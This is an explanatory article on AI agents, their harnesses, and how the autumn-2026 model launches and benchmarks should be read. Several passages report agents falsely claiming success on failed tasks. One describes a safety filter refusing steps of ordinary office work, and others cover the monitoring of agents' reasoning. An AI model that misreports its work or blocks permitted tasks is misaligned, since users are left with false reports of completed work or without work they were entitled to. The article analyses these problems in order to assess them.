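# AI agents as the aim of frontier model releases, and what claims about them mean in practice

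## What an AI agent is and how model releases came to be about agents

An AI agent is an AI model, nearly always a large language model, that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, receives the result, and chooses the next action until the task is done or something stops it. For example, an agent with a browser and a payment card can buy a train ticket to Leeds rather than just list the trains, as a chatbot would. Since late 2024, the leading AI companies have presented most of their new models as a basis for agents, and their announcements now discuss at length how much work a model can finish on its own.

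### One small task, step by step

Suppose someone asks a model to move Thursday's design review to a time next week when everyone is free. The model takes in text or images and produces text, so it cannot reach a calendar on its own. It needs other software to connect it to the outside world. This software is called a harness, or sometimes a scaffold.

The harness first assembles the model's input: the developer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool (search the calendar, look up free times, change an event, send a message) and the user's request. The model's first output is a tool call, a short structured request that names one tool and its inputs, roughly "search calendar, Thursday, design review". The harness runs the search and adds the result to the conversation (one event, 15:00, four people, Room 2). It then sends the whole conversation back to the model, which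 outputs a second tool call to look up times next week when those four people are free.

The tool returns two slots, Tuesday at 10:00 and Friday at 16:00. The model picks Tuesday and calls the tool that changes the event, but gets an error because somebody else has Room 2 on Tuesday morning. A capable model uses its next call to look for another room and the one after that to book it. The model then writes "Moved to Tuesday at 10:00, Room 5". Because that message contains no tool call, the harness stops there.

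Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from December 2024, describes agents as typically just "LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, from April 2025, describes them in nearly the same way. OpenAI's software kit calls the model repeatedly until the model returns a message without a tool call or uses a tool that the developer has marked as the final output. An error or a cap on the number of turns can also end a run. The cap is there because a model that keeps getting the same error may otherwise keep trying, at its owner's expense.

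The model keeps nothing from one step to the next, so at each step it works from what the harness sends it. The context window limits how much text and how many images the model can take into account at once. Moving a meeting uses far less than that limit, but a long programming job reaches it. The harness then has to drop the oldest material or replace it with a summary (developers call this compaction), and the model loses any details the summary leaves out.

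Splitting the work is one way around the limit. A lead agent rearranging a conference with two hundred speakers could hand each day's schedule to a subagent and take back only a short result. A subagent is another copy of a model, with its own instructions and a fresh context window. The lead agent calls it like any other tool. OpenAI's guide calls this the manager pattern and advises developers to get what they can out of a single agent first, since every extra one adds complexity and overhead.

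### What the model supplies and what the harness supplies

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, defines an agent as a pair $(m, h)$ of a model and a harness. The harness consists of three procedures, $h = (C_h, U_h, T_h)$. The first, $C_h$, selects the instructions, tool descriptions and history that make up the context $c_t$ at step $t$. The second, $U_h$, carries out the model's actions and updates the record, and the third, $T_h$, ends the episode. The model supplies a probability distribution over responses to the context, $\pi_m(\cdot \mid c_t)$. A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, therefore always scores the model and harness together.

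In the calendar example, the model picked Tuesday and reacted to the room error. The harness determined whether the error message arrived in a readable form, whether the list of free slots was still in the model's context when it needed a second choice, and how many tries it got.

The harness can greatly affect a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games that come without instructions, and it compares the number of moves a model needs with a human baseline. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on it. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also discarded the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters.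 When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write, and companies bill by the token).

OpenAI has an interest in this finding, and its post ends by recommending its own newer programming interface. But ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, then ran the comparison itself. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, says that OpenAI's next model scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% in one that preserves reasoning between requests, both at the maximum reasoning setting. The higher-scoring run was also cheaper, at about $17,000 against $26,000. At a slightly lower reasoning setting, the second harness reached 99.9%, which became the widely repeated figure. News coverage compared it with GPT-5.6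 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own launch story did the same. When both models used the standard harness, the gain was still large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

ARC Prize now publishes both figures, reasoning that a minimal shared harness compares models on equal terms, while a company's preferred harness shows how well its model works with the features built for it. The second figure matters more to a customer who plans to use OpenAI's own products.

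*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that harnesses matter this much for ordinary work. Its thesis is that on long tasks, among models of similar strength, the harness often accounts for at least as much of the variation in scores as the model. On SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. The scores of six leading models in the standardised harness differed by at most 4.9 points.

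Most such comparisons are weak because they run each combination of model and harness only once, and an agent's score can vary between runs. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) control for this by repeating runs with nothing changed. They tested seven models in three widely used coding harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real open-source software. On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same harness. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 to 38 of the 45 in every harness. Liu and Han estimate that with only 45 tasks they would miss a 12-point gap about half the time, so they also ran four of the models on the remaining tasks, where they could bound eight of twelve differences between harnesses within 5 points.

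There were exceptions. With one Qwen model, the open-source harness OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points, apparently because it does not continue a response that hits the length limit. With a DeepSeek model, it led a simpler harness by 14 points. Costs varied even more erratically. For some models the most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest, while for another it cost three to four times as much.

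These results are probably compatible. All three coding harnesses let the model see its earlier work, whereas the ARC harness withheld something that OpenAI trains its models to use. A poorly matched harness can ruin a model's score, but the differences among adequate harnesses are often no larger than noise. The kind of task also matters. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different harnesses agree on the ranking of the same models, and its estimates range from 0.151 on a web-browsing benchmark (with a very wide margin of error) to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. A launch score from a company's own harness is therefore decent evidence about that company's product, but weaker evidence about the same model in other companies' software.

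### Which products count as agents

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) recounts how computer scientists have used the word "agent" since the 1970s without settling what it means. In a note on Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison complains that most people who use the term assume everyone else shares their definition. He praises the guide for stating a definition and sticking to it.

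That definition depends on who decides the next step. In a workflow, a programmer fixes the path in advance and the model fills in particular steps, while an agent's model directs the process and chooses its own tools. A workflow for moving meetings would find the event, fetch the free times, ask a model to pick one and write the choice to the calendar, in that order, every time. If Room 2 is taken, the workflow fails unless the programmer planned for that case. Anthropic calls both designs "agentic systems" but reserves "agent" for the second. It advises customers to use the simplest design that works, which for many applications is a single well-prepared call to a model.

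Microsoft uses the term much more broadly. Its explainer for businesses describes agents ranging from "simple prompt-and-response agents" to fully autonomous ones that execute a whole process. Microsoft's catalogue of agents includes the Interpreter in Teams, which translates a speaker's words into another language in an imitation of their voice. The Interpreter does not seem to meet Anthropic's definition, since it only translates speech and the model has no next step to choose. Techzine remarked at the time that Microsoft was stretching the term. Google also uses it broadly. Its Agent Designer lets office staff build what Talbott (2026), in *7 highlights from Google Cloud Next ‘26*, calls "custom, trigger-based workflows", which sound a lot like the workflows Anthropic contrasts with agents.

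OpenAI has more than one definition of an agent. The practical guide requires the model to control how the work proceeds, and excludes simple chatbots. But OpenAI's *Building agents*, a beginner's course, requires only instructions, guardrails and tools for acting on the user's behalf. The fixed meeting workflow seems to meet the course's definition but not the guide's.

Researchers who count agents have needed a stricter definition. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes a product only if, among other things, it can reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, can change things as well as read them, and can adapt to new kinds of task. The index covers 30 products, including Claude Code, because it can do general work by writing code, but excludes GitHub Copilot as too narrow. An assistant that could only reschedule meetings would meet the first two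 conditions but fail the third.

This confusion causes problems for users. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study in which people misjudged when they needed to take over from an agent, and some avoided giving it instructions at all because they could not tell how far it would go. Since the label alone does not settle that, a buyer has to find out what the product can change without asking, and whether a programmer or the model determines the order of steps.

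### What an agent has to be able to do

The first requirement is choosing the right tool and giving it the right inputs. A model that gets this wrong can move the wrong meeting, or write "Done" without having called any tool. The tool's design strongly affects how well the model does this. In the agent Anthropic built for SWE-bench, the model moved to a different folder and then kept making mistakes with file locations written relative to the current folder. Anthropic changed the tool to require full locations, and the mistakes stopped. According to OpenAI's guide, some agents can handle more than fifteen clearly distinct tools, while others struggle with fewer than ten that overlap.

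An agent has to plan its steps in the right order. If it announces the new time to four people before checking their calendars, it has planned badly even though it used every tool correctly. It also has to notice when something goes wrong. Anthropic's guide stresses that an agent needs "ground truth" from its surroundings at each step, such as the result of a tool call or of running code. If the model ignores the room error and reports success, nobody finds out until Tuesday morning. Reporting success falsely is worse than stopping and admitting failure, and a small chance of it at each step adds up over a long run.

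An agent doing long tasks also has to keep track of what it has done and what the user has ruled out. In the ARC-AGI-3 episode, GPT-5.6 Sol spent a long time on every move and made little progress because it had access to its past moves but not the reasoning behind them. In an office, an agent with the same problem might redo finished work or suggest Friday ten steps after the user ruled it out.

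The last ability is knowing when to ask. If two events on Thursday match "design review", the agent should check which one the user meant. But if it checks after every step, it saves the user little work. Developers also set some rules for this in advance, rather than relying only on the model's judgement. OpenAI's guide suggests rating each tool by whether it can change data, whether the change is reversible and how much money is at stake, and having the harness pause before the agent uses a risky one.

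### How launches came to be about agents

The commercial push began in earnest in October 2024. Axios' *The era of AI agents is just getting started* (2024) reported that Microsoft had announced agents to qualify sales leads and deal with suppliers, some of them included in a subscription at $30 per worker per month. The same month Anthropic released a test version of computer use, in which a model operates ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard.

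Google released an experimental version of its flagship model Gemini 2.0 in December 2024. In *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, Hassabis (2024), who heads Google DeepMind, presented it as a model "for the agentic era" because it could plan, follow complex instructions, handle long contexts, call tools and respond faster. He did not list recovering from mistakes. Developers could use the experimental model that day, and the Gemini app had a chat version, but the agents were still prototypes. Project Mariner, which worked in a browser, scored 83.5% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on real websites, but Hassabis conceded that it was slow and not always accurate. It could act only in the tab the user had open, and it asked for confirmation before buying anything. Jules, an agent for programmers, planned fixes for software issues and carried them out under a developer's supervision.

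Products followed in 2025. OpenAI released Operator, which used a browser, in January, and Anthropic released Claude Code in February. OpenAI then released its coding agent Codex in May and a general ChatGPT agent in July. Of the 30 products in the index by Staufer and colleagues, 24 first appeared or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025. The largest group in the index was the 13 products for automating business processes, and only five products worked mainly through a browser or a device's screen.

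By 2026 the slogan about an agentic era had become repetitive. In April Talbott wrote that "we’ve officially entered the agentic era", sixteen months after Google had launched a model for it. At Google's I/O conference in May, its chief executive, Pichai (2026, *I/O 2026*), placed the company "firmly in our agentic Gemini era". The products had changed more than the wording. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the first in a series that Pichai said combined "frontier intelligence with action". Gemini Spark, a personal agent built on Gemini 3.5, runs around the clock on Google's own machines, so it keeps working when the user's laptop is shut. Pichai also named its harness, Antigravity, on stage. Spark went first to selected testers, with a beta for subscribers to Google's Ultra plan in the United States due a week later.

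The shift to agents is partly technical. Models got better at calling tools and recovering from errors, and programming suited agents particularly well because automated tests tell the agent whether its code works. The companies have also been fairly open about their commercial motives. OpenAI's *A business leader’s guide to working with agents* suggests that customers build agents to power their own "revenue-generating features." Anthropic's guide points to customer-service firms that charge only for problems their agents resolve, a pricing model that makes sense for finished work but not for conversation. Pichai told his audience that people now want to see value from AI in the products they use every day.

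Agents also use far more of the tokens that the companies sell. At each step, the model reprocesses the conversation up to that point, so a fifty-step task can use many times the tokens of fifty separate questions. Google's products processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024 and more than 3.2 quadrillion two years later, but that total is a poor measure of agent use because it covers all Google's products, including Search. Google's internal developer tools are a better measure, and their usage rose from half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 to more than three trillion in May. Usage on this scale helps justify Google's infrastructure spending, which the company expected to reach $180 to $190 billion in 2026, about six times its 2022 figure.

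Pichai said that many companies were already using up their annual token budgets, "and it's only May", and he offered 3.5 Flash, at less than half the price of comparable models, as a solution. He calculated that a company processing a trillion tokens a day could save over a billion dollars a year by moving 80% of its work to the cheaper model. Few companies process nearly that much, since he said elsewhere in the speech that a little over 375 Google Cloud customers had each processed a trillion tokens in the whole previous year.

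## What three launches of autumn 2026 claimed

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a model that fills in online forms, updates customer records and tests software, and that can ask its user a question while it continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer. On 30 September, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a model for coding, office work and cyber defence. The model became available to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, presents the model as the company's "strongest lead agent", able to work for days and coordinate hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand.

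OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the broadest claim. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he told reporters that he personally believes OpenAI has reached artificial general intelligence, and left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Most of the material in the launch documents is narrower. They contain benchmark scores, demonstrations, customer quotations, accounts of in-house use, safety results and terms of access, which deserve very different amounts of trust.

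### Demonstrations, customers and in-house use

In one of its examples, OpenAI said Astra could cut an apartment search from six hours to under ten minutes, NDTV reported. A footnote in the launch post explains that the times given for demonstrations are the elapsed times of the actual runs, and that the clips are edited excerpts. Viewers therefore cannot see what happened between the cuts, or tell whether this was the first attempt or whether a careful person would have shortlisted the same apartments.

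One success is enough to establish some claims. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's new models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, meaning that they rewrote it in a language that software can check line by line. OpenAI published two results on prime numbers with its launch. One, which Astra helped to prove, is that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 186 apart, where the best earlier bound was 240. A correct proof stays correct however many attempts failed before it. But a customer who gives an agent three hundred expense claims wants to know how many it will get wrong, and a single impressive result doesn't show that.

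Customer quotations are weak evidence because the company picks them, but some are better than others. Google DeepMind quotes the financial analysis firm Kepler, which found that Gemini 4 matched models built by its analysts on more than 99% of figures. This result at least has a stated test and standard, although a multi-year set of accounts contains enough figures that a few could still be wrong. Another customer reports success on 100% of long-running tasks but doesn't give the number of tasks. Box, a document storage company, measured a 14% improvement in accuracy over Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, so the figure doesn't help in choosing between Google and its competitors. A more careful medical customer said that its good results came from about 200 synthetic patient charts and that it was still checking the model on real ones.

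It helps to check what a quotation refers to. In the business version of OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, published a week after the launch, Serena Ge of the data company Datacurve praises Astra for a new record of 74% on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark. The launch post's table lists Astra at 74.1%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 73.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 73.7%, so Astra leads by 0.3 points. Ge also says that Astra needed fewer steps and tokens, which may matter more. The headline of TechRadar's article on Fable 5.2, *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*, shows a buyer only that someone was pleased with the model.

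Stories of in-house use are helpful because the company can see the whole job. OpenAI's engineers used Astra to find a memory problem that was slowing down coding sessions in a test environment, and their fix cut the delay per turn by a factor of 25 while raising peak memory use by roughly 30%. This is a good anecdote because it includes a measured result and admits a drawback. OpenAI's staff also used Astra to help edit three hours of footage into a video that got over 550,000 views in four days, though the views probably reflect interest in Astra more than the quality of the editing. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. But these users work alongside the people who trained the model, and neither company lists the jobs its staff gave up on.

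### One row of a results table

Benchmark scores do reflect failures. All three companies report scores on AutomationBench, a test of office work. Astra scored 41.4%, Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%, and Argon scored 51.3%. Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google released after Argon, scored 53.9%.

The benchmark comes from Zapier, whose software connects office applications. Shepard and Salimans (2026), in *AutomationBench*, say they started from the kinds of workflow that had drawn negative feedback from users of Zapier's own agents. They had AI models write fictional tasks based on those workflows, in sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources, and then made the easy ones harder. Each task sets up a small simulated company, drawing on 47 imitation applications. The agent gets one message and cannot ask anyone questions. It has two tools, one that searches the documentation of about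 500 possible operations and one that carries out an operation.

In a worked example from Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, the agent receives a message that the firm has closed the Meridian Corp platform deal, with a request to mark the deal as won and notify the right team. The customer database contains three similar deals, with Meridian Corp (€120,000), Meridian Solutions ($150,000) and Meridian Corporation ($95,000). The spreadsheets give two exchange rates, 1.10 from 10 January and 1.30 from 25 January, and two sizes for the customer, "Mid-Market" from December and "Enterprise" from January. The newest entries apply, so the deal is worth €120,000 × 1.30 = $156,000 and the customer counts as Enterprise.

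The agent has to find an email containing the rules for who gets notified. The executive team must be told about enterprise deals, and so must the support team if the customer has a serious support case open. There is such a case, but it is filed under the customer's parent company.

When the agent stops, a program checks six things: that the right deal is closed, that both of the right teams received the correct details, and that three wrong teams received nothing. An agent that gets five of the six right scores zero. Zapier records partial credit only for diagnosis, and the agent's closing message does not affect the score.

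The leaderboard uses 657 private tasks, so one percentage point is between six and seven finished tasks. Astra's score works out at 272 tasks, Fable 5.2's at 338 and Carbon's at 354. Argon's is 337, one fewer than Fable 5.2. Zapier finds that repeating a run typically moves a score by less than a point, so Carbon's lead of 16 tasks over Fable 5.2 is probably more than run-to-run luck. But the tasks are themselves a sample of office work, and with $n = 657$ tasks and a pass rate $p$ near one half, the standard error of a score is

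$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{657}} \approx 0.02,$$

or about two points. A fresh set of 657 tasks could easily put Fable 5.2 ahead of Carbon. It would be unlikely to erase Astra's deficit of ten points or more.

Shepard and Salimans deliberately planted traps in the tasks, so a score of 51.4% does not mean that an agent can do half of a company's office work. On a separate set of simple tasks with explicit instructions, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that scored 1.5% on the benchmark, passed 97%. An agent should do better than 51.4% at a firm whose spreadsheet has only one exchange rate, or where it can ask which Meridian the boss meant.

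The score also doesn't measure how reliably an agent reports its failures. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 reported success in 72% of the tasks it failed, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91%. These are older models, and newer ones may report failure more reliably. But two agents that both score 51.4% could still differ widely in this respect, and the one that reports its failures would be far more useful to a buyer.

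The test results evidently come from Zapier, since Google's table credits it and the three companies' tables agree to the decimal on every model they share. The tables do not always agree. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Astra has 64.6% in OpenAI's table, 68.1% in Anthropic's and 63.3% in Google's, which uses figures from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

The effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it acts, is harder to determine. OpenAI reports the best score at any effort, and Anthropic reports the score at the highest available effort unless it notes otherwise. These rules can produce different numbers because more effort does not always raise the score, and no table gives the setting used for each AutomationBench score. On an earlier version of Zapier's leaderboard, Carbon's best marketing, support and finance results came at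 medium effort, while Fable 5.2's best placings came at its two highest settings.

Effort also affects the cost. In April, GPT-5.4 scored 7.6% at high effort for $1.93 a task, and 1.2% with no reasoning for $0.19. The price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about half as much as Opus 4.7 but cost a cent more per task because it generated many more tokens.

The top score on this benchmark rose from 9.9% in April to over 50% about seven months later. Some of the rise may come from practice, since Zapier publishes 600 tasks that companies can train on and keeps only the scored ones private. Zapier has also revised the benchmark, so the April scores may not be strictly comparable. Still, the practice is in work customers want done, such as updating customer records, and the rise is too large to put down to quirks of the test.

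### Two scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3

Astra's most famous score, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, came from a harness that preserves its reasoning. It scored 62.7% in the benchmark's standard harness. The launch table shows only the 99.9%, next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in the standard harness and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. A footnote discloses that OpenAI ran Astra in its own harness, "which changes two settings to better match real-world performance", and adds that the changes do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3.

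OpenAI had made the same two changes for Sol in July. Its reason is fair up to a point, because developers who use its API can make them too. ARC Prize calls this set-up the Provider Adapter, and cannot read the hidden reasoning that the adapter keeps. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes.

ARC Prize ran both at every effort setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
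|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did almost equally well at every effort setting when it kept its memory. Without that memory, it did far better with more effort, probably because much of the effort went into repeating reasoning it had already done. The Next Web pointed out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no extra reasoning than in the standard harness at maximum effort.

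Rival models can also gain from better harnesses. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

ARC Prize does not dispute that Astra played well. In the adapter at maximum effort, it needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is the median among players who finished the level, from a pool of about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize had not selected for puzzle skill. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, but writes that frontier models generally play a game about as efficiently as people do once they understand it. It is still "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. In OpenAI's post, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize likewise says only that Astra effectively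 reached human parity "on the benchmark".

The launch table also changed after publication. Fortune compared archived copies and found five altered figures, according to The Next Web. Astra's rate on an internal hallucination test went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, fell from 87.8% to 78% and then settled at 83%. Sol's score on a test of recent software vulnerabilities rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, which made Astra's lead look smaller. According to a footnote, Sol's lower figure was due to the benchmark's limit of 300 turns. The language editions still differ. The Filipino edition of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists Claude Fable 5 at 90.2% on FrontierMath, while the English edition lists it at 87.8%.

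OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations carry a few points of noise. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more critical and used the word "benchmaxxing", meaning rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. They also noticed that OpenAI's technical documentation omits the number of questions in the hallucination test. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI thinks that scores naturally shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggests that companies state what changed when they revise a score. This would take very little work, and until companies do it, differences of two or three points in a launch table are not worth acting on.

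### Safety results and terms of access

OpenAI tells its business customers that Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than Sol in an internal test of computer use (2.4% against 22.0% in the launch table). A test like this can show that one model behaves better than another on the same hard cases. It can't be used to estimate how often Astra will misbehave in a customer's business, because OpenAI chose the cases to provoke misbehaviour and ran them in a simpler set-up than its products use, without the usual confirmations. OpenAI also reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, which is easier to believe because it reflects badly on the company.

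The terms of access get little space, but they affect buyers directly. Astra is off by default for enterprise customers at launch until an administrator enables it. The administrator can limit it to approved websites and applications, and confirmation policies can require a person's approval before consequential actions. These precautions are sensible, but they make the product less independent than the agents in the benchmark tables. On AutomationBench, for example, agents act without human approval. A company that requires approvals will have fewer serious mistakes but more interruptions, and no published score measures how the product performs with approvals on.

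Automated checks can also interrupt an agent's work. If OpenAI's monitoring flags a task in ChatGPT or in its coding product Codex, the user may have to review the action before the agent continues. In the API, the task stops. OpenAI concedes that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Such interruptions are a bigger problem when the agent is meant to run unattended, such as overnight. Google DeepMind also monitors Argon's reasoning and actions and stops it when necessary.

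A weaker model may do part of a job given to Fable 5.2. Anthropic's safeguards route many requests about cybersecurity to Claude Opus 4.8 and many about biology to Claude Opus 5. This happens automatically in most Claude applications, but API customers have to set it up themselves. This can also affect office work. When Zapier tested the previous model, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 handled 260 of the 657 AutomationBench tasks, about 40%, because Fable's safety filter had refused some step. Fable 5.1's score of 31.4% includes those tasks, but Zapier's cost figure leaves out the charges for Opus 5.

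Zapier ran Fable 5.2 with Anthropic's default fallbacks too, but gives no such count for it. The 51.4% is therefore the result of a combination of models. This is fair, since customers can get the same combination, but Fable may not have done all the work.

The reverse happens elsewhere in Anthropic's table. The cybersecurity and protein design rows give results for Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model without Fable's strong safeguards in those fields. Only approved organisations may use Mythos. Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days by default, which some law firms and hospitals may not be able to accept, though eligible customers can avoid it. For most everyday coding and office work, Anthropic recommends starting with Claude Opus 5.5.

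### Independent rankings and newer models

Artificial Analysis tests models from all the companies and combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. OpenAI included the results in its launch table for Astra, which it announced as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Astra scored 61.2, barely above Sol's 60.9 and below three Claude models. Fable 5.1 had the highest score, 65.7. The Next Web reports that Astra cost 75% more per task than Sol at maximum effort. It also reports that Astra did much better on long office tasks and made far fewer factual errors, but did worse on some other tasks, including banking support and scientific programming. These results are probably more useful than the launch post to someone who already pays for Sol.

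Artificial Analysis has since made the index harder, so scores from different versions can't be compared. Fable 5.1, though unchanged, scored 65.7 on version 4.1.1 and 49 on version 5.0. TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2*, an entry in a business directory, records a score of 65 for the new model, first among 74 models on 10 November. Comparing that with Fable 5.1's old 65.7 would wrongly suggest that Anthropic had made no progress between the two releases. The table below compares scores on the index, mostly as Google DeepMind quotes them, with scores on AutomationBench.

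| Model | AutomationBench | Intelligence Index 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 53.9% | 59 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 51.4% | 65 (presumably version 5) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 51.3% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.5% | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.4% | 57 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.4% | 49 |

Argon beats Astra by ten points on office workflows and trails it by seven on the index. Both results are valid, because the index averages over many kinds of task, most of which are irrelevant to a company that wants its sales records updated. Models with similar scores on a single benchmark can also fail different tasks. In April, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly the same AutomationBench score, yet Gemini failed 71% of the tasks that Opus passed. A buyer would learn more by testing the models on fifty of its own tasks than by reading any of these rankings.

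OpenAI's launch post quotes Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, the research organisation behind FrontierMath: "The story is: end of one era, start of another." OpenAI placed the quote above its results in mathematics and science. The remark is an informed outsider's judgement, but it includes no measurement and has no bearing on whether Astra can route a sales notice.

All three launch models already have newer rivals. Google has added Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon since Argon, and Neon scores 56.3% on AutomationBench. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scores 41.3%, a tenth of a point below the original Astra. (Google's table for Hydrogen also lists 76.1% on something called AutomationBench-AA, apparently Artificial Analysis's variant. It is a different test, and Hydrogen has not overtaken Neon.)

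Fable 5.2 held second place in marketing and in human resources on Zapier's earlier leaderboard. Within a month of its release, it was no longer in the top two for any kind of work. Neon now leads or shares the lead in four of the six kinds of work. In sales, it is ahead of Argon by one task, with 69 (58.97%) to Argon's 68 (58.12%). In operations, Neon at low effort ties with Carbon at high effort. Human resources remains the hardest area, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads it at maximum effort with 52 of 120 tasks.

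## Operating a computer through its screen

Zapier's test gives an agent a direct connection to every application it needs, but plenty of real software offers none. An old booking system or a supplier's web portal, for example, may accept input only from a person at a screen. With computer use, the model works from screenshots and operates the mouse and keyboard. This appeals to AI companies because the agent can in principle use any program its owner can, without a developer building a connection first.

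### One click at a time

Suppose the office calendar holding Thursday's design review is an old desktop program. The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the user's request. The model has to locate the review in the image, which researchers call grounding, and then output an action, such as a double click 812 pixels from the left edge and 344 from the top. The harness performs the click, waits briefly for the program to respond and takes a new screenshot, which the model uses to check whether the right event has opened.

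It then clicks on the date field, deletes the old date, types the new one, does the same for the time and clicks "Save". It has to look at the screen again afterwards, because the program may have shown a warning that somebody else has booked Room 2.

A direct tool call does all this in a single request and returns either a confirmation or an error in plain text. Doing it through the screen takes perhaps a dozen steps, and each can fail. The click may land on the neighbouring event, the window may not have finished loading, or a software update may have moved the button. Some screens change between the screenshot and the click. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a paper by the research group XLANG Lab and collaborators that introduces a benchmark of the same name, describes a booking task in which a pop-up keeps moving.

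Models have become much better at clicking in the right place. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating controls in screenshots of professional software, OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at 92.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 76.9%. A missed click is often harmless because the model can see the mistake in the next screenshot, but correcting it takes time.

Slowness has been a serious weakness of computer use. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) found that agents took tens of minutes on tasks that people finish in a few, and traced the delay to large model calls for planning and reflection. XLANG Lab's tests also add a three-second pause after every action. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 actions a task when taking one action at a time, so the pauses alone took about 16 minutes per task.

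One remedy is to let the model send several actions at once. This cut the number of times Claude Opus 4.8 had to look at the screen from about 190 per task to 103, and its score rose slightly. Another is to give the agent a terminal, so that it can change a spreadsheet with a few lines of code instead of clicking through the cells. In XLANG Lab's tests, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and programming interfaces, while Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between those and the screen. A "computer use" score therefore often measures a mixture of clicking and programming, and a model that relies on a terminal will probably do worse than its score suggests on software without one, such as an old booking system.

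### The original OSWorld

OSWorld is the benchmark the companies quote most often for this ability. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* describes the first version, released in April 2024, as 369 tasks in real desktop environments, including file operations, changes to an application's settings, and jobs that involve several programs. Epoch AI's *OSWorld* explains that scripts check the state of the machine when the agent stops. If the task is to rename a folder, the script looks for a folder with the new name, regardless of whether the agent used a menu or a keyboard shortcut.

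When the benchmark was introduced, the best model finished 12.24% of the tasks, against 72.36% for individual human participants, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru. Models clicked in the wrong places, didn't know how the software worked, and recovered badly from mistakes. Anthropic reported 14.9% for its first computer-use model in October 2024, and OpenAI reported 38.1% for the model behind Operator in January 2025.

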